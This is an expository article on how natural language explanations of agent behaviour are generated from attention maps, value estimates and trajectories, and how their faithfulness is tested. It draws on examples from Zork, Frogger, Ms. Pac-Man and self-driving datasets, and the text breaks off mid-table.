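# Natural language explanations of agent behaviour from attention and whole trajectories

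## What an explanation of an agent's action has to do

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts on it. Self-driving cars, game-playing programs and language models that call software tools are all agents. A natural language explanation of an agent's behaviour gives the reason for an action in ordinary words, for instance "the car slows down because the light is red". Most such agents choose their actions with neural networks, whose inner workings are long lists of numbers, so people can't read the reason directly from them. Some component has to write the explanation, and it needs evidence to base it on.

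Much of the research concerns reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by whether they explain the agent's behaviour as a whole, one sequence of steps, or one action in one situation. Even a single action is often hard to explain, because the reason for it can lie many steps away.

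### One episode of Zork

Text games make good examples because the situation and the action are already in words. The player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "open window", and reads what happened. In Zork, the player explores a white house and the caves beneath it in search of treasure. Ryu, Fang and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on Zork and, in *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*, printed one of its runs step by step with the agent's internal estimates.

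The *state* is the agent's situation at one step, such as where the player stands, what the player carries, and whether the trap door is open. Zork shows the agent only part of this, as text about the current room and the player's belongings. Such a partial view is called an *observation*. An *action* is a command. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, here a neural network that takes in the observation and assigns a probability to each possible command. A *reward* is a number that the environment returns after an action, here the points that the game adds to the score. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

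By step 7 of the printed run, the agent has climbed in through the kitchen window, pushed aside a rug in the living room and opened the trap door under it.

| Step | Situation | Action | Reward | Critic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Living room, trap door open, lantern on the trophy case | take lantern | 0 | 29.0 |
| 8 | Living room, lantern in hand | go down | 25 | 30.9 |
| 9–10 | Pitch dark | two commands that have no effect | 0 | 6.2 |
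| 11 | Pitch dark | turn on lantern | 0 | 6.2 |
| 12 | Cellar, now lit | go south | 0 | 7.5 |

Taking the lantern brings no immediate reward, so an agent that considered only the next reward would have no reason to do it. Reinforcement learning instead uses the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action and then following the policy. The *critic value* of a state is the agent's own estimate of the return from that state, before it chooses an action. The name comes from a common design in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another part, the critic, estimates the return.

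At step 7 the critic gave taking the lantern a Q-value of 29.3 and going down through the trap door 17.8. One step later, with the lantern in hand, the Q-value of going down was 30.6. During training, the estimate for an action moves towards the reward just received plus γ times the critic value of the next state. Going down earns 25 points, which raises the value of standing in the living room with the lantern. That in turn raises the Q-value of picking the lantern up, even though picking it up earns no points. The printed figures fit a γ of about 0.95, since 0 + 0.95 × 30.86 comes to 29.3 for taking the lantern.

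The player needs the lantern to survive the cellar, where a monster called the grue eats anyone who enters without a light source. *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) describes the cellar as a bottleneck, a state that every successful player has to get through. The player must already have the lantern and must light it, but the game rewards neither step. In the dark at step 10, the agent's critic gave lighting the lantern a Q-value of 7.0 and walking north a Q-value of −9.6.

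Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, used the same lamp to motivate HEX-RL, a text-game agent that explains its own moves. They describe the lamp as something the player picks up early and uses only "much later". In the run above, the agent lights the lamp four steps after taking it. In another agent's log, from *Interactive Fiction Game Playing as Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent picks up the lantern at step 22 for no points and receives a reward of 25 at step 26. The gap varies and can be quite short, but the payoff comes at a later step than the pickup in each case.

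### Why the current state is not enough

An *immediate explanation* explains an action by the state in which the agent took it. For step 7, it might be "I take the lantern because the lantern is on the trophy case." This is true and shows that the action was possible. But an elvish sword was hanging above the same trophy case, and an equally true sentence would have explained taking the sword, so the explanation doesn't show why the agent chose the lantern instead.

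A *trajectory-level explanation* uses earlier or later steps of the run: "I take the lantern because I will need light in the cellar." This gives a reason to take the lantern rather than the sword. The example is imperfect because the game's text at step 7 mentions a staircase leading down into darkness, from which a human reader would infer the need for light. A sensible-sounding explanation can't establish whether the agent's network used those words.

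Ryu and colleagues' agent chooses from the current observation alone, with no memory of earlier steps, so the cellar at step 9 can't have caused the choice at step 7. The text on the screen and the network's settings caused it, and earlier visits to the cellar had shaped those settings during training. A trajectory-level explanation describes what the action was good for, which is often what a person wants to know, but it doesn't identify what in the network produced the action.

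The same need arises outside games. Language-model agents work through tasks by calling tools and reading the results. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that explanations of these agents should account for the trajectory. People ask why an agent abandoned a strategy or carried a wrong belief from one step to the next, and no single input and output will contain the answer.

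### What attention weights are

Many methods that produce immediate explanations start from *attention*, a mechanism inside the network that sets how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer. Suppose the agent holds three facts about the living room: the lantern is on the trophy case, the trap door is open, and the sword hangs on the wall. The network computes a score for each, say 2, 1 and 0. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

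The network then multiplies each fact's vector, a list of numbers that represents the fact, by the fact's weight and adds up the results. The sum goes on to the layers that choose the action. Training adjusts how the network computes the scores, so that the sums lead to actions with higher returns. Several methods explain an action more or less by citing the fact with the largest weight, as in "I took the lantern because the lantern is on the trophy case".

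The weights alone don't justify the sentence. Suppose, for simplicity, that each fact is a single number: 0.1 for the lantern, 2 for the trap door and 1 for the sword. The weighted sum is 0.067 + 0.48 + 0.09, or about 0.64. The lantern gets two thirds of the attention but supplies a tenth of the result, while the trap door gets a quarter of the attention and supplies three quarters. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) generalises this by defining a part's contribution to the output as its attention weight, times the length of its vector relative to the length of the output, times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the cosine is negative, the part subtracts from the output, and more attention makes it subtract more. The paper also compares four measures of importance by using each to choose which pieces of text to remove from the input of several language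 models, and raw attention weights were the worst guide.

In the toy example, weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 also give 0.64. The layers above would receive the same number and choose the same action, even though the trap door now gets no attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found the same effect in trained networks. A classifier made the same negative prediction for a film review whether its attention fell on "waste" or on quite different words, including "was".

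A low attention weight is somewhat better evidence than a high one, at least in simple designs. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, argue that the image regions a driving controller attends to may affect its output, but other regions cannot. That depends on attention being the only route from input to output. The inference is shakier in transformers, the design behind large language models, because they have many attention mechanisms working side by side and in layers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports on a transformer trained on a number-theory task. The input position with the largest causal effect on the answer received almost no attention in the attention mechanism listed for comparison, and one of the two positions that received the most attention was not among the ten most influential.

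### Faithful and plausible explanations

The basic question about an explanation is whether it has anything to do with what happened in the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse: *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, and *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other.

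In Zork's kitchen, the agent of Ryu and colleagues goes west into the living room when its score is 10. Suppose a program explained this move by saying, "I go west because the passage leads further into the house." Most readers would accept that. But when the researchers kept the kitchen text the same and changed only the score in the agent's input, from 10 to 45, the agent went east. The Q-value of west fell from 23.7 to 5.0, and that of east from 18.4 to 6.0. Ryu and colleagues suspect that the agent uses the score to work out how far the game has progressed. The program's comment doesn't mention the score, even though changing the score changed the agent's choice. One could call the comment incomplete rather than false, since the passage west does have to exist, but it is unfaithful as an account of why the agent went west rather than east.

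On another visit to the same kitchen, the agent was carrying a painting, which earns points in the living room's trophy case, and its choice of west did not depend on the score in this way. The comment about the passage would still fail to give the reason for the choice, though a comment about the painting would come close. So the faithfulness of an explanation can vary from one decision to the next, even for one agent in one room. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counter-example.

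A *rationalisation* is an explanation written without access to what the agent computed. Kim and colleagues contrast it with what they call introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. A rationalisation can be correct. Someone who knows Zork would say that the agent took the lantern because the cellar is dark, and they might be right, but they would say the same about an agent that grabs every object in sight. Language-model agents often write out their reasoning as they go, but Chaduvula and colleagues point out that this reasoning can also differ from what drove the behaviour.

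Access to the network's internals helps, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness, as the attention example shows. Asking people to rate explanations helps little. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the system's reasoning. Because human ratings measure plausibility, faithfulness has to be tested in other ways, such as removing the part of the input that the explanation cites and checking whether the action changes. Even these tests are indirect, because nobody can observe the decision process, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can differ between tasks and between models.

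### Three kinds of evidence

The methods that turn an agent's behaviour into sentences draw mainly on attention, measures of success and the order of events in trajectories. They answer different questions, each involving the lantern.

Attention is evidence about which parts of the current observation the network weighted most when it chose an action. At best, it gives us the fact about the trophy case.

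Measures of success, such as Q-values, critic values or an estimated probability of completing the task, help identify when the agent's choice mattered. In the dark at step 10, lighting the lantern has a Q-value of 7.0, while every other command that would have had an effect has a Q-value of about −6.6 or lower. A state like this, in which the outcome depends on the action, is called a *critical state*. In the living room at step 8, the agent could light the lantern at once (30.0) or go down first (30.6), so the choice hardly matters. These measures can identify which actions deserve an explanation, but they don't explain them, and they are only as good as the agent's estimates.

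The order of events is evidence of which steps depend on which others, but it can mislead. Across many runs the agent lights the lantern only after taking it, so a program can write "I take the lantern so that I can light it later". In the printed run the agent also pushes the rug aside before taking the lantern, although it could have taken the lantern first. A trained policy tends to repeat the same sequence of actions, so the rug might move first even in hundreds of runs, and a program that counted sequences would wrongly infer that taking the lantern depends on moving the rug.

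## Sentences tied to what a controller attends to (2017–2018)

A program can write convincing explanations without any of these kinds of evidence. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built one for Frogger, an arcade game in which the player moves a frog up the screen, past rows of cars and then over floating logs. They treated explanation as translation. Translation software learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. In the Frogger system, the first language was a string of symbols for the agent's situation and move, and the second was English.

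### Reasons collected from players

Twelve people on three continents played Frogger while thinking aloud, then matched their transcribed remarks to their moves, producing 225 pairs of a move and a spoken reason. Ehsan and colleagues used the pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generate sentences resembling the players' remarks. The choice of rule depends on the state before the move, the move, and the state after it. Because a known rule produced every training sentence, the researchers could later check whether a new sentence suited its situation.

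The translating network is an encoder-decoder. The encoder reads the symbols in order and compresses them into a list of numbers, and the decoder uses that list to write a sentence one word at a time. Ehsan and colleagues counted a sentence as right if the correct rule could have produced the grammar sentence most similar to it. On three maps, with obstacles covering 25%, 50% and 75% of the space, the network's sentences matched the correct rule 77.7%, 68.7% and 80.0% of the time, respectively. Always using the map's most common rule would have been right at most 20.4% of the time.

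So the network learned when each kind of remark is appropriate. But its remarks aren't tied to the agent's decision, because it uses no information from inside the agent. The grammar generated a sentence for every combination of state, move and resulting state, so the researchers could have trained the network without an agent. The network would write the same sentence for an agent that jumps left to avoid a truck and for one that always jumps left at that spot.

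Ehsan and colleagues define a rationalisation as the explanation a human would probably give after making the same move, and they point out that people also invent plausible reasons when pressed. They wanted explanations that are quick to produce and easy for non-experts to follow, and they suggest adding other methods where accuracy matters.

They also tested whether people liked the results by asking 53 people to imagine living in a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. Three robots made identical moves. One gave rationalisations, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers for the value of its options. The robot that gave rationalisations was ranked first most often. One participant felt able to get into its mind, although the network that wrote the sentences had no access to how any robot made its decisions.

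The group then trained on players' speech instead of using a grammar. In *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues paused the game for ten seconds after each move and switched on the player's microphone. They collected more than 2,000 explanations from sixty players. They trained one explainer on a 7 × 7 window around the frog and another on the whole board. In a study with 128 raters, both did better than a randomly chosen human explanation but worse than one chosen by three researchers.

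The two explainers were meant to differ in style. The one given the window tends to cite nearby dangers, while the one given the whole board tends to cite reasons that involve planning. This is a bit alarming for faithfulness, since a designer could make the same agent sound short-sighted or far-sighted by changing what the explainer receives. A later version, in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), gives one explainer the same window that the agent needs to learn the game. This should discourage the explainer from citing things the agent couldn't have seen, though the agent might still ignore most of what is in the window.

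### Attention inside the explainer

An explainer trained on human explanations learns how people interpret the game, which may not be how the agent plays it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues, a group that included researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, raised this objection in *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2019) and tried to avoid the problem in their work on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts.

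The training sentences came from object saliency maps, which score the objects on the screen by how strongly they influence the network playing the game. People still wrote the fixed rules for turning a map into a sentence about which way the character was moving, what it was chasing and what it was avoiding, but the sentences now depended partly on the network.

The explainer's encoder turns five successive screenshots into 90 grids of 21 × 21 numbers, and each grid records where some visual feature appears. An attention mechanism weights these features, and a decoder writes the sentence word by word. Wang and colleagues compared four variants of the attention mechanism. They scored the sentences with BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words a sentence shares with the reference sentence. A perfect match scores 1.

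| Attention | How it weights the features | BLEU-4, training images | BLEU-4, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Passes on all features equally | 0.635 | 0.487 |
| Global | Computes one set of weights and keeps it for the whole sentence | 0.236 | 0.221 |
| Adaptive | Computes new weights for each word, from the previous word and the decoder's state | 0.786 | 0.493 |
| Object | Works like adaptive attention, with added maps of where each kind of object is | 0.412 | 0.382 |

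Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive attention works best. It had a large lead on the training images, but on the 2,050 test images it beat full attention, which selects nothing, by only 0.006. The two named the right direction about equally often (64.3% and 64.2%), and full attention was better at naming the right object (79.2% against 71.5%). The choice of encoder mattered much more. When they kept full attention but swapped in two standard image-recognition encoders, the test score fell to 0.319 with one and 0.224 with the other. They attribute the drop to the screenshots looking so alike that ordinary encoders can hardly distinguish them.

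The 64% figure points to a bigger problem, which is that the explainer receives the screenshots but not the agent's chosen move, so it has to guess both the move and the reason for it. When it guesses the move wrong, it explains something the agent didn't do.

The attention also belongs to the explainer, which is separate from the network that plays the game. Wang and colleagues show a screenshot on which a ghost lights up while the decoder writes the sentence, and they suggest that such pictures could increase people's trust in the agent. The bright area marks the features that the explainer used to choose its words, but the playing network may have given the ghost much more or much less weight.

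### Connecting the explainer to the controller

In 2018, Kim and colleagues described a driving system with a controller, which predicts how to drive, and an explainer, which writes sentences such as "the car slows down because the light is red". They made the explainer's attention depend on the controller's.

The controller learned by imitating human drivers. It takes the latest four frames from a dashboard camera, along with measurements such as the car's speed, and predicts the driver's acceleration and change of course. The experiments tested it only on recorded video.

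An image encoder first divides the view into a 12 × 20 grid and represents each of the 240 regions with a vector x of 64 numbers. The controller then computes an attention weight α for each region and forms the weighted sum

y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₄₀x₂₄₀.

This sum goes to an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a memory of earlier frames, and further layers produce the two driving commands. As a small exception to the attention weighting, Kim and colleagues start the LSTM's memory with a plain average over all regions of the first frame, so those regions can influence the output regardless of their attention weights.

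If the controller spreads its attention over half the picture, the weights give little help in choosing a reason. Kim and colleagues therefore added a penalty for spread-out attention. For each frame, training minimises

(a − â)² + (c − ĉ)² + λ_c H(α),

where a and c are the driver's actual acceleration and change of course, â and ĉ are the controller's predictions, and H is the entropy of the attention weights, −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ. Entropy is zero when a single region has all the attention. When all 240 regions share it equally, the entropy is log 240, or about 5.5. The number λ_c sets how strongly training favours concentrated attention over accurate driving.

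After training the controller, Kim and colleagues froze it and trained the explainer, a second LSTM. The explainer receives the controller's two commands, so unlike the Ms. Pac-Man explainer, it doesn't have to infer the action. Kim and colleagues tried two ways of connecting the explainer to the controller's attention.

In *strong alignment*, the explainer reuses the controller's weighted sum y and has no attention of its own over the image. If the controller gave almost no weight to a cyclist, the explainer's input contains almost no information about the cyclist.

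In *weak alignment*, the explainer computes its own attention map, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's map. The penalty is

L_a = λ_a Σₜ Σᵢ αᶜₜ,ᵢ (log αᶜₜ,ᵢ − log αʲₜ,ᵢ),

where αᶜ is the controller's weight for region i in frame t, αʲ is the explainer's, and λ_a sets the strength of the penalty. The inner sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two maps are identical.

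Suppose the picture has two regions, a traffic light and the car ahead. If the controller divides its attention equally and the explainer gives 0.98 to the light and 0.02 to the car, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.98) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.02), or about 1.27. If we swap the maps, so that the controller attends almost entirely to the light and the explainer divides its attention equally, the divergence is only about 0.60. The penalty is larger when the explainer neglects something the controller attends to than when it attends to something extra, which leaves the explainer some room to mention things the controller gave little weight.

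The explainer also has to weight frames, because an action can last several seconds. For each word k, it computes a weight β for every frame t and generates the word from the weighted sum z_k = Σₜ β_k,ₜ yₜ. This *temporal attention* allows the word "red" to depend mainly on the frames in which the traffic light is clearest. Neither kind of alignment constrains these weights. The explainer can use the whole clip, while the controller has only the frames up to the current moment. In principle, the explainer could explain why the car began to brake by citing a pedestrian who appeared a second later.

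For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained an explainer with its own attention and no alignment penalty. They call its output rationalisation, but this explainer still receives the controller's commands, so it is less detached from the system it explains than the Frogger explainer. The comparison isolates the effect of tying the explainer's attention to the controller's.

### The BDD-X dataset and the results

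Kim and colleagues built the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X) to train the explainer. It contains 6,984 dashboard-camera videos from human-driven cars, each about 40 seconds long, for a total of more than 77 hours and over 26,000 actions. Paid annotators who knew US driving rules watched the videos, imagining they were driving instructors. For each action, they marked the start and end and wrote separately what the driver did and why. One wrote that the car was moving into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

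Kim and colleagues compared the generated explanations with the annotators' using several measures, of which CIDEr-D shows the clearest differences. Like BLEU, it counts shared sequences of words, but it gives less weight to sequences that are common in the dataset, such as "the car is". Scores here are multiplied by 100 and can exceed 100. When two annotators marked roughly the same stretch of video, their explanations scored 97.49 against each other, compared with 28.39 for explanations chosen at random.

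The table sets these scores beside the controller's average errors. A dash means that Kim and colleagues reported no result.

| λ_c | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Course error (degrees) | CIDEr-D, no alignment | CIDEr-D, strong alignment | CIDEr-D, weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06 | 61.99 | 62.24 | 64.19 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10 | – | 63.36 | 68.56 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17 | – | 66.09 | 69.52 |
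| 1000 | 5.02 | 6.94 | – | – | – |

The main result is a rise from 61.99 without alignment to 69.52 with weak alignment, but the second system also has a controller with concentrated attention. With λ_c at zero for both, weak alignment adds only 2.2 points. The other 5.3 points appear when the entropy penalty is added. Concentrated attention may well help because the explainer is aligned with it, but there is no unaligned run at λ_c = 100 for comparison.

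Concentrated attention also makes the controller less accurate. At λ_c = 100, the setting with the best explanations, the error in acceleration is 17% higher than with no penalty, and the error in course is about 2% higher. At 1000 the acceleration error more than doubles. Kim and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight, which seems fair for λ_c = 10 and a little generous for 100. Choosing the most accurate controller would therefore mean accepting lower-scoring explanations.

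Human judges saw much less difference. Kim and colleagues chose 250 clips at random and had three people rate each explanation, counting it as correct if at least two of them found it so. The judges accepted 64.0% of the unaligned explanations (160 clips), 62.4% of the strongly aligned ones (156) and 66.0% of the weakly aligned ones (165). A rate near 65% on a sample of this size has a standard error of about three percentage points, so both differences from the unaligned rate could easily be due to chance.

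Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment may have done worse because the controller attends to places where something important *could* be, such as a corner where there might be a stop sign, which confuses the explainer. If they are right, a faithful explanation would sometimes be "the car slows down because there might have been a stop sign". Observers would rarely write that, so an explainer that learns from them would have little chance to learn it.

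### What agreement with observers measures

All the BDD-X scores depend on how closely the explainer matches an annotator's guess, made from video, about why the human driver acted. The explainer is supposed to give the controller's reasons, but the controller learned to reproduce the driver's commands and may have used quite different cues. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their reference sentences are rationalisations and that nobody can collect true explanations from a controller. They take the higher scores as a sign that alignment makes explanations more plausible to people, which is reasonable, but the scores don't test whether the explanations are faithful to the controller.

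An explanation that agrees with the annotator's can even be less faithful to the controller than one that disagrees. Suppose a car slows down at a red light behind another car, and its controller responds only to the brake lights ahead. If the annotator writes "because the light is red", an explainer that writes the same words gets full marks despite misdescribing the controller, while one that correctly writes "because the car ahead is braking" loses marks. Removing the traffic light from the picture would help to show which explanation is right. Kim and colleagues didn't try this, and they left causal filtering, which discards attended regions that have no effect on the output, to future work.

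Alignment alone doesn't solve this, because it governs only where the explainer attends. The explainer still learns its wording from the annotators. Once it has identified that the car is stopping, it can come fairly close to their explanations by giving stock reasons. "Traffic" and "light" are the two most frequent content words in the BDD-X explanations. Kim and colleagues also compared explanations for clips where two annotators had described the action in identical words. The two annotators' explanations scored 200.72 against each other. An explanation taken from a different video with the same description scored 136.72, about two thirds as much.

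One defence of the higher scores is that a controller's attention probably wouldn't improve agreement with people unless it carried some information about what people consider relevant. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the controller attended to the vehicle in front. The aligned explainers wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the unaligned explainer attended elsewhere and wrote that the car was turning right. The aligned sentence is the better candidate for a faithful explanation because it at least cites something the controller attended to. It may still not be faithful, because the controller might have made the same prediction with that vehicle painted out.

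Using the driver's own words would remove one layer of guessing. In *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (2023) rebuilt the strongly aligned model and trained it separately on two datasets: the 70% of BDD-X that they could obtain, and 9.5 hours of London driving in which the drivers commented aloud. Its explanations had BLEU scores, out of 100, of 0.33 on BDD-X and 41.11 on the London data. Kühn and colleagues suggest that the live commentary may have helped, but the London sentences also followed a fixed pattern and used only 34 different words, which makes them far easier to match. Even live commentary is evidence about the driver rather than the controller.

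Later systems have raised the BDD-X score, but it remains unclear what the score measures. *ADAPT* (2023), a captioning model for driving videos, reached 102.6 on explanations, against 69.5 for weak alignment. Pairs of annotators scored 97.49 when compared with each other, though on a different set of clips. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that handle both images and text on driving questions. With the images removed, the models still wrote plausible answers and often scored about as well on text measures as before.

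Many current driving systems use a single vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and then plans a path that can depend on that text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that for one such model, Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, the text described a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, but the planned path ended on that side in only 71 of them.

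## Tests of whether attention shows what caused an action (2017–2025)

An attention map is better evidence of what caused an action if the agent gets visual information only through attention. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari-playing agent on this principle in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. Information from the current frame can affect the agent's choice of action only through an attention mechanism, an arrangement called an *attention bottleneck*.

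### What a bottleneck guarantees

An image network turns each frame into a grid of 27 × 20 cells. Each cell has a short vector for computing attention (the key) and a longer vector that holds the content (the value). Both include a fixed code for the cell's position, because the agent later adds the cells together and their positions would otherwise be lost.

An LSTM chooses the actions. At each step it uses its memory of earlier steps to produce four *queries*, vectors a bit like search terms. For each query, the agent scores every cell by how well its key matches the query, and a softmax turns the 540 scores into weights. The agent then computes the weighted sum of the values. The four sums are all that the LSTM receives from the current frame.

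Across 57 games, the agent with the bottleneck had a median score of 407% of human level, compared with 285% for a network without one.

Some of the attention patterns in the maps are sensible. In Ms. Pac-Man, attention runs along the corridors ahead of the character. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention follow the player's ship, one on each side, and the ship moves away when a bullet crosses one of them. Mott and colleagues call these spots trip wires. When a trip wire has no bullet in it, the agent may be staying put for that reason. A program that explains actions by naming the most attended object would struggle with this case, because the spot contains no object to name.

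If a cell's weight is zero, its value adds nothing to the sum and can't affect the action by that route. Softmax weights never quite reach zero, so hundreds of tiny weights could together still affect the action. Mott and colleagues tested this by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero, rescaling the rest, and having the agent play four games again. Its scores stayed broadly the same, so the cells with high attention held most of the information it needed to play well.

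But the guarantee covers cells of the grid, not the objects on the screen that an explanation describes. Before attention is applied, the image network combines neighbouring pixels, and a recurrent layer mixes each cell with its neighbours again at every step. In principle, information about a distant ghost could spread across the grid to a cell next to the player. The attention map would then highlight the area around the player, even though the ghost caused the move.

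Information can also influence an action without passing through the bottleneck at that step. The LSTM receives its previous action and latest reward directly, and its memory allows an enemy seen several steps ago to influence an action even if the agent no longer attends to that enemy. A bottleneck also doesn't ensure that attended input affects the action, since the later layers may not use it.

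In one test, Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot did nothing because the fish existed only in the picture, and the agent turned back and fired again. Since only the picture had changed, the fish must have caused the response. This is good evidence about one conspicuous enemy, but it doesn't establish that everything the agent attends to affects its actions.

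They also blurred each point in the image in turn and measured how much the action probabilities changed, which gave a saliency map of points instead of objects. In the Ms. Pac-Man frames they show, this map agrees well with the attention map, but one query's attention matches the places that affect the action, while another's matches the places that affect the critic value. An explanation based on the second query could name something that changed the agent's estimate of its prospects but had little to do with its move.

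### Removing what a controller attended to

Many of the regions a network attends to do not affect its output. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) measured how many such regions there were in a steering controller that preceded the one behind the BDD-X explanations. They expected to find some because their network, like the later one, also attends to places where something useful might be, such as trees and bushes where road signs often stand.

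To find the regions that do matter, they used a *perturbation test*, which changes part of the input and measures what happens to the output. Their version, causal filtering, works on a short stretch of video:

1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the image and smooth it.
2. Scatter 500 points at random over the frames, with more points where attention is higher.
3. Group points that lie close together in space and time into clusters, and discard the stragglers.
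4. Draw the tightest outline without dents (a convex hull) around each cluster in each frame.
5. Set all the pixels inside one cluster's outline to zero, which makes them black, and measure how much worse the controller's steering predictions become.
6. Restore the pixels, repeat for the other clusters, and keep only those whose removal has an effect.

On two driving datasets, the filter removed 62% and 58% of the attended clusters because they had no significant effect. A program that picked an attended cluster at random and named it as the cause of an action would therefore be wrong more often than right. Picking the brightest cluster might work better, but these percentages don't distinguish bright clusters from faint ones.

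The percentages could be too high for two reasons. Step 5 measures accuracy against the human driver's steering, so a cluster can change the steering without making it less accurate and still count as having no effect. The filter also removes one cluster at a time. If the left and right lane markings carry the same information, the controller needs only one of them, and the filter may discard both.

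Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* that covering pixels with a patch of constant colour adds information as well as removing it. A black patch on the road might look like an obstacle, and the controller might swerve because of the patch rather than the missing scenery.

Shi and colleagues reversed the test for agents that were already trained. They trained a second network to produce a mask m, which multiplies each pixel of the state s by a number between 0 and 1. Training makes the mask as small as possible while keeping π(m ⊙ s) ≈ π(s), where π is the policy and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The agent should therefore act nearly the same when it sees only the selected part of the picture.

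Removing a region tests whether the agent needs it, and keeping only that region tests whether it is enough. The left lane marking could be enough without being needed, if the right one would do just as well. In that case, "because of the left lane marking" would be a misleading explanation. The mask also darkens the rest of the image, so the agent is still tested on unnatural pictures.

### The dispute in language processing

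Language processing researchers argued about the same problem in 2019, using text classifiers. In one of a larger set of experiments by Jain and Wallace, a film review got the same negative prediction with attention on "waste" or on "was". Most of their networks used LSTMs to read the text in both directions and produce a vector at each word. Attention then weighted these vectors.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input. The other was the change in the output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the words identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention had a τ of about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with deletion. Ignoring ties, a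 τ of 0.37 means the two measures put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

With a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradient rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTMs lowered the agreement, because the vector at one word can contain information from all the others. Mott and colleagues' grid has the same weakness, since the vector at one position can contain information from other positions.

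They then shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times. This often hardly changed the prediction, even when a single word had held much of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to about 0.69. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the network had predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words clearly indicate the diagnosis.

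Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights after the network computed them, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce such weights. Alternative weights are also easy to find when a classifier reduces texts averaging 179 words to one number each. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation isn't false just because another one fits the same prediction.

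In their own experiments, they first forced the network to weight all words equally. On two news-sorting tasks, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped those tasks, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting point. For some texts, the attention weights already varied a good deal between these networks, which makes the alternative weights for those texts less striking.

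Next they trained an *adversary*, a complete network that imitates the original's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere. For each text, training minimises

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b),

where ŷ_a and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original, α_a and α_b are their attention weights, and TVD is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no task is just the difference in predicted probability. A larger λ pushes the attention further away.

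Their last test used a much simpler model that processes each word separately and takes its attention weights from another network. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this model too. The table gives F1 scores on four tasks. SST is a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| Model | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
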